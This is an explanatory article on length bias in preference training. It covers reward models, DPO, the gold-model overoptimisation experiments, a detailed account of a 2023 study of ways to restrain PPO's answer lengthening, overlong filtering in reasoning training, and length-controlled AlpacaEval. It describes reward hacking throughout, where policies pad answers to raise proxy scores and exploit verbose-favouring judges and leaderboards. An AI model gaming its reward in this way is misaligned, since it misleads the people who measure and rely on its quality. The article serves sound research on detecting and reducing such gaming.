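# Response-length filtering, data reuse and reward hacking in RLHF

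## Preference training, length bias and reward hacking

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. This stage follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Comparisons are useful because most people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one. When people supply the comparisons and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Another model can also supply the comparisons.

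Preference training often makes answers longer as well as better liked, and some of the measured improvement can come from the extra length. How much comes from length depends partly on which long responses developers leave out, which of the model's own samples they train it on, and how many times they reuse each sample.

### From a prompt to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, gives an outdated two-word answer, "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user prefers GPT-4's answer, which is correct and 33 words long.

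In the usual pipeline, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model and ask a labeller to choose one. Each record then holds a prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected response $y_l$ (the loser).

To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. If the first of two responses leads the second by a margin $m = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a labeller prefers the first is

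$$\Pr(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts. Adding ten points to every response changes no prediction, so a reward has no meaning on its own.

The reward model is typically a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number. They fit its parameters $\phi$ by minimising

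$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the recorded pairs. The loss falls whenever the chosen response gains on the rejected one, and any feature that separates the two will do. On the South African pair, a reward model that recognises the current president and a reward model that merely counts words can achieve the same loss.

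### From a reward to an updated policy

The policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers could simply push it towards high rewards, but then, as Liu and colleagues explain, it may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The standard objective therefore charges for drift:

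$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

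This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. The term $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, only makes the probabilities add up to one.

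The exponential can turn a small length bias in the reward model into a large one in the policy. If a reward model adds 0.01 points per extra token, a ten-token difference between two otherwise equal answers moves the predicted preference for the longer one from 50% to 52.5%, which hardly anyone would notice. But if one answer is the other plus 100 tokens of padding, with equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy makes the padded answer about 22,000 times as likely as the plain one. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but the direction matches earlier experiments, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight length skew in the preference data.

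Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, so training approaches the optimum using sampled responses. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises the probability of sampled responses that score better than expected and lowers that of the others. Its clipping rule removes the incentive for large changes in one update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt. It reinforces those that score above the group's average and suppresses those below it, as *OR Else* (2026) describes.

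Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward last term depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, the term cancels. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss, with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the optimum, yields

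$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward. Each update pushes up the chosen response and pushes down the rejected one, hardest on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks the wrong way round. On the South African prompt, DPO would make the long correct answer more probable relative to the short wrong one. The record contains nothing about why the user preferred it.

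### Reward hacking and the gold-model experiment

A reward model is a measurable proxy for human judgement. Reward hacking means raising the proxy's score without raising the quality it stands for. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the gap between true reward and proxy reward as $\Delta(x,y) = r^\star(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$, and treat verbosity and flattery as two ways of exploiting it. They define hacking more strictly, as a rise in the proxy that degrades the true objective. The looser definition above is more useful for length, because padding can leave an answer's quality about the same.

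Overoptimisation is the pattern that reward hacking produces in a training curve. The score keeps rising, but true quality rises only for a while, then levels off or falls. To see this, researchers must measure true quality at many points in training, and collecting human labels for all of them costs too much.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimisation. They did this with PPO and with best-of-$n$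 sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ measures the early gain and $b$ measures how quickly overoptimisation reduces it, with separate values for each method. On the best-of-$n$ curve, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more preference data both improved the gold score.

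At a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and this clearly lowered the final score. Taking the lowest score from five reward models, with a penalty weight of 0.01, prevented overoptimisation without notably lowering the final score.

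The gold model in this design is itself a reward model, which OpenAI trained on human comparisons. If the gold and proxy models both overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers will appear to have improved. Gao and colleagues say that their setting leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and they name correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not transfer.

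Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) made the newest use of the design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They asked how far a given amount of preference data lets a policy move before the gains stop. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Extra drift therefore helps only while there is enough data to support it. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The measured peaks for the smallest proxy fitted this form very well ($R^2 = 0.992$), though $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well (0.990). They selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy, so the law is still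 a conjecture for PPO and DPO runs.

### When longer is better

GPT-4's answer about South Africa was longer and better than the other answer. Some of the extra words stated the correct fact, and the advice to check a recent source was arguably useful too. A policy that learns from such pairs to write longer answers is not necessarily reward hacking.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits the quality of a response into desirability, which covers things like trustworthiness and does not depend on length, and information mass, which does depend on length. Under this split, added length is useful when it gives the reader information they want, and spurious when it raises the score without doing so.

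The amount of information a reader wants varies with the task. For summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) notes that the better length depends on how one trades brevity against coverage. Its models wrote longer summaries than the human-written references, which made labellers like them more. To control for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the human choices and set the log ratio of the two lengths to zero, which estimates the preference between equally long summaries. The model trained on human feedback still beat the supervised baseline at every length, so length did not account for the whole gain in that study. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) instead told labellers to judge how well each summary used the length it had, and length then had no significant effect on the quality ratings.

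Gao and colleagues describe two ways a real correlation between length and quality can become a bad incentive. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns that longer is always better, and optimisation then pushes the policy to lengths where this is false. Or informativeness may cause both length and quality, so selecting for length alone produces longer answers without improving them. In other experiments on the same kind of prompts, they had seen this lead to very long answers where short ones would have been preferable.

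A direct test of length bias has to hold quality fixed and vary only the length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with grade-school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), a wordier version of the same answer (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). An unbiased reward model should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise and much better when it was wordy. Several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward verbosity, had the opposite bias and could score a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues require only that length make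 no difference to the reward once correctness is fixed, so by their standard a training run that shortens answers can be as biased as one that lengthens them.

### Where length gets in, and what developers can change

Length bias can enter at four places, including the preference labels and the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that longer responses are systematically over-represented among the chosen responses in preference datasets. The reward model can learn this pattern and apply it where it no longer holds.

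The training loss can itself add length bias, even without a separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the DPO gradient encourages verbosity when chosen responses are systematically longer. *OR Else* reports that earlier researchers identified an optimisation bias in GRPO that can favour increasing length.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) notes that GPT-4 also prefers verbose answers when it is the judge comparing the finished models. Evaluators therefore now often report a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the result would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. If the judge and the reward model share a bias, reward hacking will raise an ordinary win rate and look like progress.

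Developers can counter this through three choices about data. The first is which lengths to keep. Length filtering drops responses or pairs that exceed a limit, while length balancing subsamples pairs until the chosen response is longer as often as it is shorter. Both can remove useful data. For example, a filter on the difference in length would probably discard the South African pair, including the response that names the correct president.

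They can also draw many responses per prompt instead of two, score them all, and use the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. This gives a clear contrast, but selecting for extreme scores also selects for large scoring errors. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise have equal variance and quality is normally distributed, about half of a top response's apparent lead is noise.

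Developers also choose how many times to reuse data and how old it can be. Sampling and labelling are expensive, so they make several passes (epochs) over the same pairs, or train on responses from an earlier version of the policy. In a side experiment, Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model for four epochs instead of one did not change the gold score, while training for one epoch on four times as much data improved it substantially.

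## Omitting long outputs from PPO: a study on three datasets

Researchers had reported since 2020 that RLHF makes answers longer, and most dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from RLHF came from the extra length. They also tried several ways of keeping answers short, including omitting long outputs from PPO training.

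### The models, the data and the judges

All the experiments used LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta. For each of three public preference datasets, Singhal and colleagues took an existing supervised fine-tuned version of the model, trained a reward model on the dataset and ran PPO against that reward model.

- WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. The answers average 169 tokens.
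- Stack has pairs of answers from the technical question sites of Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the chosen one. The study used 100,000 pairs, with answers averaging 236 tokens.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of short replies (45 tokens on average) in multi-turn conversations. Nobody labelled them. A language model wrote both replies, and its instructions for the rejected one included phrases such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

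Singhal and colleagues ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps on batches of 64 outputs, with a KL coefficient of 0.04. To fit each run on two graphics cards, they used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them.

They compared the finished models with AlpacaFarm, which simulates human raters. Twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, including GPT-4, chose between two models' answers to 500 held-out prompts. With that many prompts, a win rate near 50% has a sampling error of about four points either way, so many of the small differences below could be due to chance.

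Average output length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Some of the added length was padding. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the answer ran to seven sentences, covered injury risk and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. But when asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate, the trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, with a long explanation, whereas the starting model had chosen paper cups and plastic cups.

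### How much of the reward gain came from length

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted the outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bucket. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to fuller buckets. They call the result the non-length reward gain:

$$\mathrm{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar R_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar R_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right),$$

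where $n_b$ is the number of outputs in bucket $b$ from both models together, $N$ is the total number of outputs, and the two $\bar R_b$ terms are the average rewards in that bucket after PPO and before it (SFT is the supervised fine-tuned model).

Suppose there are only two buckets and each model writes 100 answers. The starting model writes 80 short answers with a reward of 0 and 20 long ones with a reward of 1, so its average is 0.2. After PPO, the model writes 20 short answers with a reward of 0.1 and 80 long ones with a reward of 1.1, so its average is 0.9, a total gain of 0.7. Within each bucket the reward rose by only 0.1, so the non-length reward gain is 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 0.6 comes from writing more long answers.

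The real results were:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share independent of length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain. A length bucket can be used to compare the two models only if both wrote answers of that length, and after PPO the WebGPT and Stack outputs barely overlapped in length with the starting model's. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on runs with three times the KL penalty, which kept the WebGPT lengths closer to the starting model's. The shares in these runs were 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. Length still explains most of the gain for WebGPT and RLCD, though 2% is probably too low for WebGPT.

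On Stack, the starting model's answers were already near the maximum length, so PPO had little room to raise the reward by lengthening them. Some of the 53.4% may be due to that limit. Singhal and colleagues also suggest that technical questions depend more on features other than length.

The measure also doesn't distinguish padding from useful content. If the starting model gives a short wrong answer and the trained model gives a long correct one, the two answers fall into different length buckets, and most of the improvement is attributed to length. The 2.0% therefore describes where the reward came from, which is different from the share of improvement that was genuine.

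### A reward that only measures length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

Here $L$ is a target length, set to 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. On WebGPT, a 156-token answer scores 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens score 0.5. Everything else about PPO stayed the same, including the KL penalty. A further comparison used the longest of eight answers drawn from the starting model.

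The table gives each method's average length and its win rate against the starting model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| Length-only PPO | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

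A reward that contains no information about quality did about as well as a learned reward model. In 2026, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cited this result as the clearest earlier example of an apparent quality gain that was mostly due to length.

The simulated judges may well like long answers, but that can't fully explain the gains from length-only PPO. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while length-only PPO averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, removing the KL penalty made the answers much longer and eliminated nearly all of the gain. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty blocks easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, because the starting model rarely produces them. The policy then has to write something closer to normal prose, which tends to be more descriptive. They didn't test this explanation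 directly.

The two kinds of PPO also look less alike when their outputs are compared directly. In the first version of the paper, Singhal and colleagues report that length-only PPO won 48% of comparisons against ordinary PPO on WebGPT, 43% on Stack and 48% on RLCD. The Stack result matters most because the two methods had almost the same output length and win rate against the starting model there. The judges still preferred ordinary PPO, so the policy had learned something besides length from the reward model. This is consistent with the higher non-length share on Stack.

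### Leaving out the long outputs

When long outputs score highest, each PPO update makes the policy's outputs longer. Omitting long outputs interrupts this process. Singhal and colleagues set a length limit, removed every output above it from each batch and replaced them with randomly chosen outputs from the same batch.

The limit was 124 tokens on WebGPT, 224 on Stack and 74 on RLCD, each 24 tokens above the starting model's rounded average length. The policy learns nothing from an output that crosses the limit, so it isn't penalised for producing one. Among the remaining outputs, the reward model can still score a 120-token answer above a 90-token one, so training can push the policy towards the limit.

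On WebGPT, the model trained with omission gave answers averaging 127 tokens, compared with 230 under standard PPO. Its answers won 48% of the time against standard PPO's, while the starting model's won 42%. Omission therefore kept most of the improvement in win rate while adding 27 tokens instead of 130. It kept less of the improvement in the reward model's score, which rose from −0.45 to −0.13, compared with 0.25 under standard PPO.

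On Stack and RLCD, training failed to increase the reward. Singhal and colleagues take this as further evidence that PPO relies on length to raise the reward, but the length limit may also have been too tight. It was only 15 tokens above the starting model's average on RLCD and 21 above on Stack, so omission probably removed many ordinary answers and replaced them with duplicates. A run with a looser limit could have distinguished between these explanations, but the paper reports only one limit per dataset.

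### Other ways to restrain PPO

Singhal and colleagues compared omission with three other changes to PPO.

The length penalty subtracts from the reward as an answer grows:

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma,$$

where $N$ here is a target close to the starting model's average length and $\sigma$ is a running average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch. An answer of length $N$ keeps its reward, and an answer twice as long loses one standard deviation.

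Reward scaling subtracts a running average from each reward and divides by $\sigma$. Developers had used it to stabilize training, not specifically to control length. Because the KL penalty isn't rescaled, the division also changes the penalty's weight relative to the reward, which may be why scaling affected length.

The stronger KL penalty uses a coefficient of 0.12 instead of 0.04, because a policy that stays closer to the starting model should write answers closer to the original length. Coefficients above 0.12 prevented the model from learning.

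The win rates below are against standard PPO, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from it.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 tokens, 42%* | 203 tokens, 42%* | 59 tokens, 37%* |
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
| Omission | 127 tokens, 48% | failed | failed |
| Reward scaling | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46%* | 82 tokens, 41%* |
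| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 tokens, 44%* |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45%* | 250 tokens, 45%* | 97 tokens, 43%* |

Nothing tested here beat standard PPO, and every successful run still produced longer answers than the starting model. Omission also had no clear advantage over reward scaling, which doesn't use length. On WebGPT, reward scaling gave almost exactly the same length and win rate, and it also worked on the other two datasets.

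So these methods may mostly slow PPO down. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping, and the same could be true of omission. The right control would be a standard PPO run stopped when its answers averaged about 127 tokens. If that model also won 48%, omission would have added nothing. None of the paper's tables includes this comparison, so it is unclear whether omission improved the trade-off between length and quality or just had the same effect as stopping PPO earlier.

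### Balancing the reward model's data

Since no change to PPO removed the dependence on length, Singhal and colleagues turned to the reward model. They first found that the longer answer was the chosen one 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. This preference for longer answers is mild, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. On WebGPT, where the preference was weakest, the correlation across eight answers to the same prompt averaged 0.72. The WebGPT reward model picked the chosen answer 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than a rule that always picks the longer one.

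Length balancing removes the tilt. If the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 200, balancing drops 100 of the 300 at random. Singhal and colleagues did this separately for each 10-token range of length differences. Given the tilts above, balancing must have discarded at least about 11% of the pairs on WebGPT, 19% on Stack and 26% on RLCD.

The study also tested two other changes to the data. Random pairing adds artificial pairs that rank a rejected answer to the right question above a chosen answer to a different question, which teaches the reward model to favor relevant answers. Confidence truncation keeps the roughly half of the pairs on which an earlier reward model was least confident.

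The table shows each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by its correlation with length.

| Reward model's data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Low-confidence half | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

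Balancing had a different result on each dataset. On WebGPT it removed the correlation but left the reward model with 52.6% accuracy, close to guessing, and Singhal and colleagues didn't use it for PPO. On RLCD the correlation barely moved, and PPO with that reward model gave 82-token answers, which won only 44% of comparisons against standard PPO.

Balancing succeeded only on Stack, where the correlation disappeared and accuracy stayed well above chance. PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter even than the starting model's 203, and they won 57% of comparisons against standard PPO. Any bias the judges had towards long answers would have counted against the balanced model.

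The balanced model may have won on Stack partly because it finished its answers. Singhal and colleagues cut off every answer at 256 tokens during evaluation, and standard PPO's answers averaged 257, so nearly all of them must have hit the limit. The sample answers in the appendix do stop in the middle of a sentence or a line of code. Random pairing gives a cleaner comparison because its answers averaged 256 tokens and so were cut off about as often. It won 58%, and length can't explain that gain. But random pairing didn't help on the other datasets: it won 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD, where its answers were longer than standard PPO's. Confidence truncation never did better than a tie.

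### Why the bias survived balancing

To see what the reward models were learning, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five epochs. After each epoch from the second onwards, they recorded the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one for every preference pair. A large positive average across these epochs means the model confidently learned the pair, and a large negative average means it confidently got the pair wrong.

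The reward models' confidence stayed close to zero on most pairs, so they learned very little from most of their data. The chosen answer was usually the longer one in pairs that the models got confidently right, and the shorter one in pairs that they got confidently wrong. This pattern grew stronger as confidence increased, and it was strongest on WebGPT.

Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs can dominate a reward model. Balancing equalises the number of pairs in each direction, but it doesn't make the difficult pairs easier to learn. Removing pairs by confidence didn't solve this either. When they removed the middle of the distribution, the remaining pairs showed the same pattern. Removing the easiest pairs from RLCD made the model less confident about the rest, and its plot looked more like WebGPT's.

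This explanation fits WebGPT well, since the balanced reward model there had almost nothing left to learn from. It is less convincing for RLCD, where the balanced model was still 73.1% accurate and so had learned something useful. Perhaps it learned to reward a feature such as detail, which distinguishes helpful replies from unhelpful ones and also makes replies longer. Its rewards would then still correlate with length after balancing, even if it didn't reward length itself. The published plots cover the original data, the data with random pairs and the truncated data, but not the balanced data, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

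### Small models and simulated judges

No human rated the trained models' outputs, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated judges may have a length bias, a problem that later evaluations tried to correct statistically. Their significance tests account for variation between prompts but not between training runs, so repeating PPO with a different random seed might change some of the smaller differences. The policies were also trained with LoRA, and training all the weights could let them learn features that they missed here.

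The reward models may have been unusually weak. The WebGPT model was only 61.5% accurate, which left PPO little besides length to optimize. Replacing LLaMA-7B with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved reward-model accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the data was a bigger problem than the model size. In the first version of the paper, Singhal and colleagues concede that companies with much larger private preference datasets, such as Meta with Llama 2, might not have the same difficulty.

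Whether longer answers score higher also depends on the objective. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO didn't make the answers longer. This makes sense, because a short refusal is often harmless. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a similar reversal in mathematics, where standard reward models gave clearly lower scores to longer solutions.

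For helpfulness, however, newer models and better reward models haven't solved the problem. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO against a reward model from 2025. The model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts, rose from 77.2 to 90.6, while its average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GRPO nearly tripled the length of the smaller Qwen3-4B's answers on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, and the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

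Li and colleagues also offer a reason why length penalties like the one in the 2023 study tend to fail. If the penalty is simply added to the reward, the policy can always earn more by writing less, even when the answer is bad. They multiply the reward by a length factor instead:

$$\hat R = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the answers sampled for the same prompt, and $\alpha$ is 0.33. An answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps about 60%. For a good answer with a reward of 0.8, doubling the length costs about 0.12. For a bad answer with a reward of 0.1, it costs less than 0.02, so there is little to gain from making bad answers shorter.

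With this change, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. The extra thousand tokens under ordinary GRPO therefore did not improve the score. This is a much better result than any PPO intervention achieved in 2023, when shorter answers came with equal or lower win rates.

### When omission makes answers longer

Omitting long outputs has become common in a different kind of training, in which reasoning models work through mathematics or programming problems in thousands of tokens. A program checks the final answer, so there is no reward model that gives long answers higher scores. Developers still need to limit the length, and they usually mark a response as wrong if it hits the limit before it reaches an answer.

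*DAPO* (2025), from a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that this punishes sound reasoning just for being long. The team instead excluded cut-off responses from the loss, a technique they call overlong filtering. This raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36.

Omitting long outputs in reasoning training is nearly the same operation as in the 2023 study, but it can have the opposite effect on length. In Singhal and colleagues' runs, it kept answers short because the long outputs would have earned high rewards. Long outputs in reasoning training would have been penalized, so omitting them removes a penalty that discourages length. In *Part I* (2025), which compares common reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, models trained with overlong filtering at a 20,000-token limit tended to write longer responses than models trained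 without it.

Whether this helps depends on how tight the limit is. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes a four-stage test on a 7-billion-parameter model, with the limit rising from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, about 30% of responses initially exceeded the limit, and filtering clearly helped. The benefit shrank at 16,000 and had almost disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained without filtering did better, scoring 71.4 against 70.2 on AIME 2024 and 48.0 against 45.1 on a programming benchmark. It also wrote more concisely. It stayed ahead even when both models could use 64,000 tokens at test time, so its advantage didn't come only from running out of space less often.

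The evidence at the tightest limit is mixed. Skywork-OR1 was also trained with an 8,000-token limit, which cut off about 40% of responses at first, according to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* notes that filtering showed no clear benefit in that work.

Developers can also exclude only some of the cut-off responses. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that, for coding models, excluding more of them made response length grow faster, though excluding 30% had nearly the same effect as excluding all of them. The best final performance came from excluding a cut-off response only if it wasn't incorrect and didn't repeat itself, so the model still learned to avoid long responses that were incorrect or repetitive.

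## Correcting win rates for length: AlpacaEval

If the judge and the reward model both overrate long answers, a win rate can't independently confirm that a rising reward reflects better answers. Such a bias in the judge may partly explain why PPO with a length-only reward did about as well as ordinary PPO in the 2023 study.

AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark from Stanford, had a judge that favoured long answers. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, giving a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval's developers randomised the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because people had shown similar biases in the data the developers analysed. Once the benchmark became a leaderboard, other developers had a reason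 to exploit the bias.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's win rate changes when it is asked for longer or shorter answers. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers are the baseline, so they score 50% by definition. The model scored 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when asked to be concise. They then tried to estimate the win rate each model would have had if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

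### The regression

For a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$\Pr(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

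The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect, which can be positive or negative. The tanh function reduces the effect of each further increase in length. Its value is 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the $\psi$ coefficients allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

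Length-Controlled AlpacaEval estimates $\gamma_x$ once, using all the models on the leaderboard, and then fits the other coefficients for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the other models' scores.

Equal lengths make the length term zero, so the length-controlled win rate simply leaves it out:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

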